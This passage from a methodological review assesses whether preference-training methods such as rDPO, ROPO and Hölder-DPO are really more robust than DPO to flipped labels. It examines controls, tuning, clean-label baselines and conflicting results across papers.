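Some of the published gains hold up, at least in part. Several methods lose less performance than DPO when labels are flipped, and one of the clearest examples comes from a paper that used the more robust method only as a baseline. But much of the typical lead over DPO already exists on clean labels. Many of the results could also have simpler explanations, such as settings that favoured the new method over DPO.

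### Controls and what each one rules out

If a method beats DPO by five points when 40 per cent of the labels are flipped, the gain may come from robustness or from something else. Each control in the table rules out one alternative cause.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train DPO and the new method on clean labels too | The new method beats DPO at any flip rate |
| Test the starting model, before preference training | The new method hardly changed the model, so flips couldn't harm it |
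| Tune β, learning rate and stopping time equally | DPO had poor settings |
| Give every method the same flipped pairs | One method drew an easier set of flips |
| Withhold the true flip rate and clean validation data | The new method used information that real users lack |
| Match the length of the responses | The judge preferred longer answers |
| Use a judge unrelated to the labelling model | The new method learned that model's tastes |
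| Remove equally many pairs at random | Training on fewer pairs helped, whichever pairs they were |

The starting model matters because a method that barely trains the model gets about the same score at every flip rate. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the model's summaries beat the dataset's preferred ones 35.2 per cent of the time. Their results don't include the model's win rate before DPO. If that was also about 35 per cent, the flips cancelled the benefit of training, but if it was 45 per cent, training made the summaries worse.

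Controlling for response length can change which method scores higher. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports a controlled comparison of DPO and ORPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ORPO led by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and trailed by 2.2 points on the raw win rate. Both gaps are within sampling error, but if a paper reported only one of these rates, its choice would determine which method appeared to win.

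In much of the ROPO paper, the judge was not independent of the training data. GPT-4 scored the responses in two of the three training datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and also judged the trained models. A method that matched GPT-4's scoring more closely would therefore score higher even if people did not like its answers any better. The TL;DR labels came from people, so those results avoid this problem.

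Liang and colleagues chose β and the learning rate on data without added flips, which a user with contaminated data couldn't do. They then searched for the best ε for rDPO and cDPO separately at each flip rate, so these two baselines got some tuning under contamination that DPO did not.

Tests of filtering need the random-removal control because filtering also shortens training. An epoch on 80 per cent of the pairs has a fifth fewer steps, and fewer steps alone can help if DPO is memorising wrong labels. Liang and colleagues and Fujisawa and colleagues both report gains from removing suspect pairs, but they compare against training on the full data, not on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set.

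### The main results side by side

The next table gives a leading result for each method. Gains are in percentage points unless stated otherwise. A dash means that the table doesn't give a detail, though the paper may.

| Method | Model and data | Highest flip rate | Measure | Test prompts | Training runs and intervals | Gain over DPO at that rate | Missing controls and other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
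| rDPO | GPT-2 Large, IMDb | 40% | Mean reward, 0 to 1 | 2,000 held-out pairs | Runs not reported; spread across reviews only | 0.11 | Starting model, stopping time |
| ROPO | Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, three datasets | 40% | Win rate | 805 or 500 | Not reported | 5.0 to 44.0 | Starting model, length, independent judge, random removal |
| Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH | 40% | Pair accuracy | – | – | 1.8 (from the GAPO paper) | Lead is no larger than on clean labels |
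| Hölder-DPO | Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B, OASST1 | 40% | Win rate | Not reported | One figure per model, no interval | 5.1 and 4.5 | Clean labels, tuning, length |
| RE-PO | Added to DPO, IPO and two other losses | – | – | – | – | – | Proof assumes a perfectly calibrated model |
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40%, by a fixed rule | Win rate | – | – | 5.4 | Flips that its own features can't describe |
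| CompassDPO | A 2.8-billion-parameter model | 30% | – | – | – | – | Flip rates above 30% |
| GAPO | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH | 40% | Pair accuracy | – | Repeated runs on clean labels only | 2.8 | Baselines that were certainly retrained |
| PLC-DPO | A 1.5-billion-parameter model, UltraFeedback | None added | Win rate against DPO | – | One run per figure | 9.0 above an even split | Known flips, repeated runs |
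| RW-DPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 30% | Win rate against clean-label DPO | – | – | More than 15.5 | Flip rates above 30% |

The gains can't be ranked because the measures and baselines differ. PLC-DPO's figure comes from comparing its answers directly with DPO's, whereas ROPO's and DPO's answers were each compared with fixed reference answers.

Some papers have better evidence than their row suggests. Fujisawa and colleagues trained each method ten times on IMDb and ten times on Golden HH. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every level of contamination on IMDb, and on Golden HH it led with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. Fixed settings could still explain part of Hölder-DPO's lead, because every method used β = 0.1, three epochs and the software's default values for nearly everything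 else.

*When Human Preferences Flip* also reports larger gains for FA-DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B than on the model in the table, though the flips in all these tests suited the method.

### How much of the lead exists on clean labels?

The ROPO paper is unusually useful here because it gives results for five methods, two models and three datasets at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 per cent. The table shows the leads of ROPO and rDPO over DPO in each case, and their robustness advantage, which is the lead with contaminated labels minus the lead with clean ones.

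| Model and data | ROPO, clean | ROPO, 40% flips | ROPO's robustness advantage | rDPO, clean | rDPO, 40% flips | rDPO's robustness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | −3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 5.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 16.0 | 26.2 | 10.2 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 8.4 | 12.7 | 4.2 | −2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
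| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 4.8 | 9.8 | 5.0 | −1.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 22.0 | 44.0 | 22.0 | −2.0 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Average | 9.6 | 17.7 | 8.1 | −1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

On average, ROPO led by 17.7 points with 40 per cent flips, but more than half of that lead was already present without flips. The remaining 8.1 points are still a substantial robustness advantage, and the advantage was positive in all six cases. Prompt sampling alone gives each of these differences a standard error of roughly two to four points. The result for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR is well beyond what such sampling would produce by chance, but several of the others are not. The paper doesn't report how many times each model was trained, so the variation between runs is unknown.

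rDPO's results are more interesting than its small leads suggest. It was worse than DPO on clean labels in all six cases and better with 40 per cent flips in all six. A method that was simply better than DPO, or that benefited from a badly tuned DPO baseline, would lead at both flip rates. Liang and colleagues conclude that rDPO can't reliably reduce the effect of noise, and at a flip rate of 20 per cent it was indeed ahead in only three of the six cases. Under heavy contamination, however, their figures are among the better evidence that rDPO works, and they come from researchers who had no reason to favour it. The separate search for ε may have contributed to the crossover, since DPO had no comparable setting to adjust.

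The same pattern appears when Liang and colleagues build up ROPO one component at a time on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback.

| Version | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

The new loss alone was 1.4 points worse than DPO on clean labels and 3.7 points better with 40 per cent of labels flipped, a robustness advantage of 5.1 points. With 805 prompts, that is about 2.2 standard errors, ignoring variation between training runs. At both flip rates, switching to the new loss added about twice as much as filtering did (3.7 points against 1.7 at 40 per cent), although Liang and colleagues describe filtering as the most effective component.

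Liang and colleagues took the clean DPO score of 90.60 in the table from the published result for Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, rather than measuring it on a model they had trained themselves. If their own DPO model scored 88 per cent on clean labels, the loss's robustness advantage would fall to 2.5 points.

Liang and colleagues take ROPO's lead on the original datasets as a sign that those datasets contain many errors. Their component results for UltraFeedback don't support this. If label errors were hurting DPO, the robust loss and the filter should have helped on the original labels, but the model trained with both scored 89.4, about a point below DPO. ROPO beat DPO only when the last component was added, which generates new responses and so gives the model extra training data. The UltraFeedback differences are within sampling error, and they report no such breakdown for TL;DR,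 where ROPO's lead on the original labels was far larger.

A method's lead over DPO can have nothing to do with flips, as with GAPO and Dr. DPO. In Cho and colleagues' test with random flips, GAPO's lead in pair accuracy stayed between 2.0 and 4.3 points from clean labels to 40 per cent flips, and Dr. DPO's stayed between 1.3 and 4.2. Neither lead grew steadily as the flip rate rose. Both methods may well be better than DPO on these data, but these results are not evidence that they are more robust to random flips.

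FA-DPO, by contrast, only matched DPO's win rate on Pythia-1B with the original UltraFeedback labels, so its whole lead with 40 per cent of the labels flipped appeared under contamination. Its robustness advantage in pair accuracy was 14.0 points.

### Beating DPO trained on clean labels

One RW-DPO result seems too good for a robust method. In Luo and colleagues' tests, RW-DPO won more than half of its comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, even though 10, 20 or 30 per cent of its own training labels were flipped. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, it was at least 15.5 points ahead of DPO trained on the same flipped labels.

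Robustness can't explain why RW-DPO beat the model trained on clean labels. A perfectly robust method would only recover what DPO learns from clean labels. One possible explanation is that the "clean" UltraFeedback labels contained errors, and that RW-DPO, unlike DPO, reduced their effect.

RW-DPO flagged too few wrong labels for this to be the main explanation. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, dropping every pair it flagged would still have left about 25 per cent of the remaining labels flipped, and RW-DPO only reduced the flagged pairs' weight. It therefore outperformed the method it was compared with despite training on data with far more errors.

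Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. The clean-label DPO model had gained about 12 points from its second epoch, so it may still have been improving when training stopped. Any method that moved the model further in the same direction could have overtaken it. Running DPO on the clean labels for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would test this. If that run also beat the original clean-label model by several points, differences in training would explain much of RW-DPO's gain.

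PLC-DPO also beats DPO on UltraFeedback without added label flips. Luo and colleagues found that it corrected clean pairs about as strongly as flipped ones, so a more effective training loss is a more likely cause of this lead than repaired labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared rDPO with DPO on the original Anthropic-HH labels. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. For GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 24.3 per cent with rDPO and 22.2 per cent with DPO. For Llama-2-7B, it was 51.2 per cent with rDPO and 45.8 per cent with DPO.

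Many labels in this dataset are probably wrong, so a robust method could help. Chowdhury and colleagues call the differences significant, but they describe the test set only as a representative subset, without giving its size. If the figures are percentage points and the two models answered separate prompts, the larger difference would need about 650 prompts to reach significance. The researchers also chose rDPO's ε by its accuracy on part of the test set, then used the same value for cDPO without a separate search. rDPO's larger gradient weights could also explain its advantage, as they could whenever it beats DPO after a fixed number of steps.

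### Where the papers disagree

rDPO was the winner in its own paper and does worse than ordinary DPO in two others. All the results in the next table have 40 per cent of labels flipped.

| Source | Model and data | Measure | DPO | rDPO | rDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, IMDb | Mean reward | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Win rate | 35.2 | 46.0 | 10.8 |
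| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 82.7 | 83.2 | 0.6 |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | NeMo-12B, OASST1 | Win rate | 60.2 | 59.9 | −0.3 |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Ministral-8B, OASST1 | Win rate | 58.0 | 57.4 | −0.6 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, flips by rule | Pair accuracy | 51.9 | 47.7 | −4.2 |

The last row is the easiest to explain, because the flips followed a rule and rDPO assumes they are random. The small deficits on OASST1 are well within sampling error.

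The IMDb results conflict more seriously, because two papers report nearly the same experiment. Fujisawa and colleagues followed Chowdhury and colleagues' setup, with the same language model, sentiment classifier and data preparation. Chowdhury and colleagues report an almost perfect mean reward of 0.99 for rDPO at a flip rate of 40 per cent. In Fujisawa and colleagues' later paper, Hölder-DPO scored highest, at 0.94, so rDPO must have scored lower.

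Training time could account for some of the difference. Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes through the data, while Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes. Since rDPO's loss has no lower bound, longer training can keep widening the margins on flipped pairs. The assumed flip rate, the learning rate and how the models sampled their reviews could matter too. A replication that changed one of these at a time would take little compute, because GPT-2 Large has fewer than a billion parameters.

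The original IMDb result is still strong in some respects. DPO trained on clean labels scored 0.99, the same as rDPO, so rDPO recovered all of the loss that the test could detect. The gap of 0.11 is far larger than the error from sampling reviews. However, the ± figures beside the averages don't measure uncertainty about the method. DPO's score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, as it would if 88 per cent of its reviews scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

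The size of rDPO's lead also depends on when training stops:

| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO, 40% flips | rDPO, 40% flips | rDPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A user who stopped DPO after 200 steps would have lost about half as much as one who trained to the end. DPO's drop to 0.72 and later recovery also suggest that it was unstable under these flips, so a second run might have looked quite different. Because clean DPO and rDPO both reach 0.99, the task is too easy to show whether rDPO does any worse than clean DPO.

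cDPO's standing varies even more. Li found it within a point of DPO on clean labels. In the ROPO paper, cDPO was 14.3 points behind DPO on clean labels for Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, and 23.8 points behind with 40 per cent flips. cDPO does weaken the preference that a model learns, but a deficit of 14 points on clean labels is hard to explain that way when the smallest assumed flip rates should give nearly the same loss as DPO.

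The ROPO paper prints the cDPO loss with its weights swapped, putting ε on the given label and $1-\varepsilon$ on the opposite one. With ε below one half, that loss trains the model to prefer the rejected response. This may be only a misprint, in which case the results stand, but if the code has the same error, the reported cDPO results are for a method that nobody proposed. The Hölder-DPO paper also misprints the cDPO loss, in a different way. Readers therefore need to check the code before accepting claims that a new method beats cDPO.

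IPO's ranking against DPO changes between models within a single paper. With 40 per cent of TL;DR labels flipped, Liang and colleagues found IPO 16.4 points ahead of DPO on Llama-2-7B but 4.4 points behind on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, IPO also beat rDPO by 5.6 points, although IPO has no correction for flipped labels. The 20.8-point difference in IPO's margin over DPO is more than four times the standard error from sampling prompts. It must therefore come from the models, their settings or random variation between training runs, any of which could produce a "robustness gain" of similar size.

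Dr. DPO's performance as a baseline varies between papers. On OASST1, where the flips were random, it came second to Hölder-DPO and ahead of DPO on both models. In the GAPO paper's test with length-dependent flips, it was 7.1 points behind DPO at a flip rate of 40 per cent. The different types of error probably explain this disagreement.

### How far tuning can move a ranking

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, on equal terms. They started each method from a supervised fine-tuned model, then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, for at least 24 combinations per method.

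Their most striking result concerns ASFT, a method that usually has no β. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one as two separate goals. When they added a β to its loss and tuned it, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR rose by 43.4 points, to 87.2 per cent. Adjusting one number on unmodified labels thus produced a gain nearly as large as ROPO's biggest lead over DPO with 40 per cent of labels flipped.

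ORPO went from trailing DPO to scoring slightly higher when its training setup changed. With ORPO's usual one-stage training, the 8-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for DPO. ORPO reached 24.1 per cent with a separate round of fine-tuning first and no fine-tuning term in its loss. Researchers could defend using either version as the ORPO baseline, but their choice would greatly affect how any other method looked by comparison.

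After tuning, all eight methods won between 87 and 93 per cent of comparisons on TL;DR, and DPO won 91.2 per cent. The DPO results in the ROPO paper look low by comparison. On unmodified labels, Liang and colleagues' DPO models won 63.0 per cent (Mistral-7B) and 56.8 per cent (Llama-2-7B) against the dataset's preferred summaries, while ROPO won about 79 per cent with either model. A smaller model trained with ordinary DPO on the same kind of human preferences had a higher win rate than all four of these models.

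Besides using different settings, the newer study used a later base model and a later version of GPT-4 as judge, and its reference summaries may be different. Even so, the result weakens the argument that errors in TL;DR explain ROPO's lead of 16 to 22 points on clean labels, because a well-tuned DPO model won nine comparisons out of ten despite those errors. Liang and colleagues tried five learning rates but only two values of β, 0.1 and 0.5, and used 0.5 for summaries.

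The choice of β may matter more once labels are flipped, because random flips shrink the margins that DPO learns and a smaller β can partly restore them. Liang and colleagues kept the β that worked best on unmodified data. This larger value held DPO close to its starting model at the flip rates where it needed to move further. DPO with β = 0.1 would have been a stronger baseline to compare with ROPO at a flip rate of 40 per cent.

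On harder tasks, the methods still differed after tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues distinguish pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two responses, from pointwise losses, which score each response on its own. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, and ASFT and three others are pointwise. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one separated the scores most clearly (p = 0.014). With the 3-billion-parameter model, the evidence for a difference was mixed.

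This matters for the robust methods because nearly all of them use pairwise losses. Within that group, DPO had the lowest ArenaHard score at 19.0, but SimPO's 2.5-point lead was within sampling error. If a new pairwise method beats DPO by 10 or 20 points on clean labels, a weak baseline or extra training data is therefore a more likely explanation than a much better loss.

Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have chosen each method's best setting by its score on the final benchmarks, which favours settings that scored well by chance. They checked for this effect by averaging each method's three best settings, and the two groups remained separate on the 8-billion-parameter model. The printed intervals seem to reflect variation from the choice of prompts but not from repeated training. The main experiments contain no deliberately flipped labels, so they show how much tuning can change a ranking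 but not which method would rank first under heavy contamination.

SimPO's results fit the same account. With default settings, it scored far below DPO in Li's comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models. After Gorbatovski and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, it had the best ArenaHard score on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two studies used different tasks and models, but default settings are still a poor basis for calling a method weak.

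Using the same settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair. Fujisawa and colleagues trained every method for three epochs. That may suit Hölder-DPO, whose reward on IMDb kept rising with more training, but it can penalise DPO. In the ROPO paper, DPO's win rate on TL;DR with Mistral-7B and 40 per cent of labels flipped peaked at 49.6 per cent but was 44.6 per cent after the third epoch. That 5.0-point drop is about as large as Hölder-DPO's lead over DPO on OASST1. It isn't known whether DPO would also have done better on OASST1 with less training.

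Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison. At a flip rate of 20 per cent on TL;DR, their reported DPO scores match those from DPO's first epoch, when it did best, while their ROPO scores match those from ROPO's third. Comparing the two methods after the same number of epochs gives a different result. The figures below are ROPO's leads over DPO on Llama-2-7B.

| Epochs | Clean labels | 20% flips | Robustness advantage |
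|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 16.0 | −9.0 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 38.8 | 16.8 |

Flipping labels narrowed ROPO's lead over DPO after one epoch but widened it after three, because DPO got worse with repeated passes through the flipped labels while ROPO improved. On these data, ROPO's robustness seems to be mainly an ability to train for longer without memorising wrong labels. Its filtering and new responses probably contribute, since they change the data between rounds. The larger lead after three epochs would be the wrong figure to rely on for someone who plans to train for only one.
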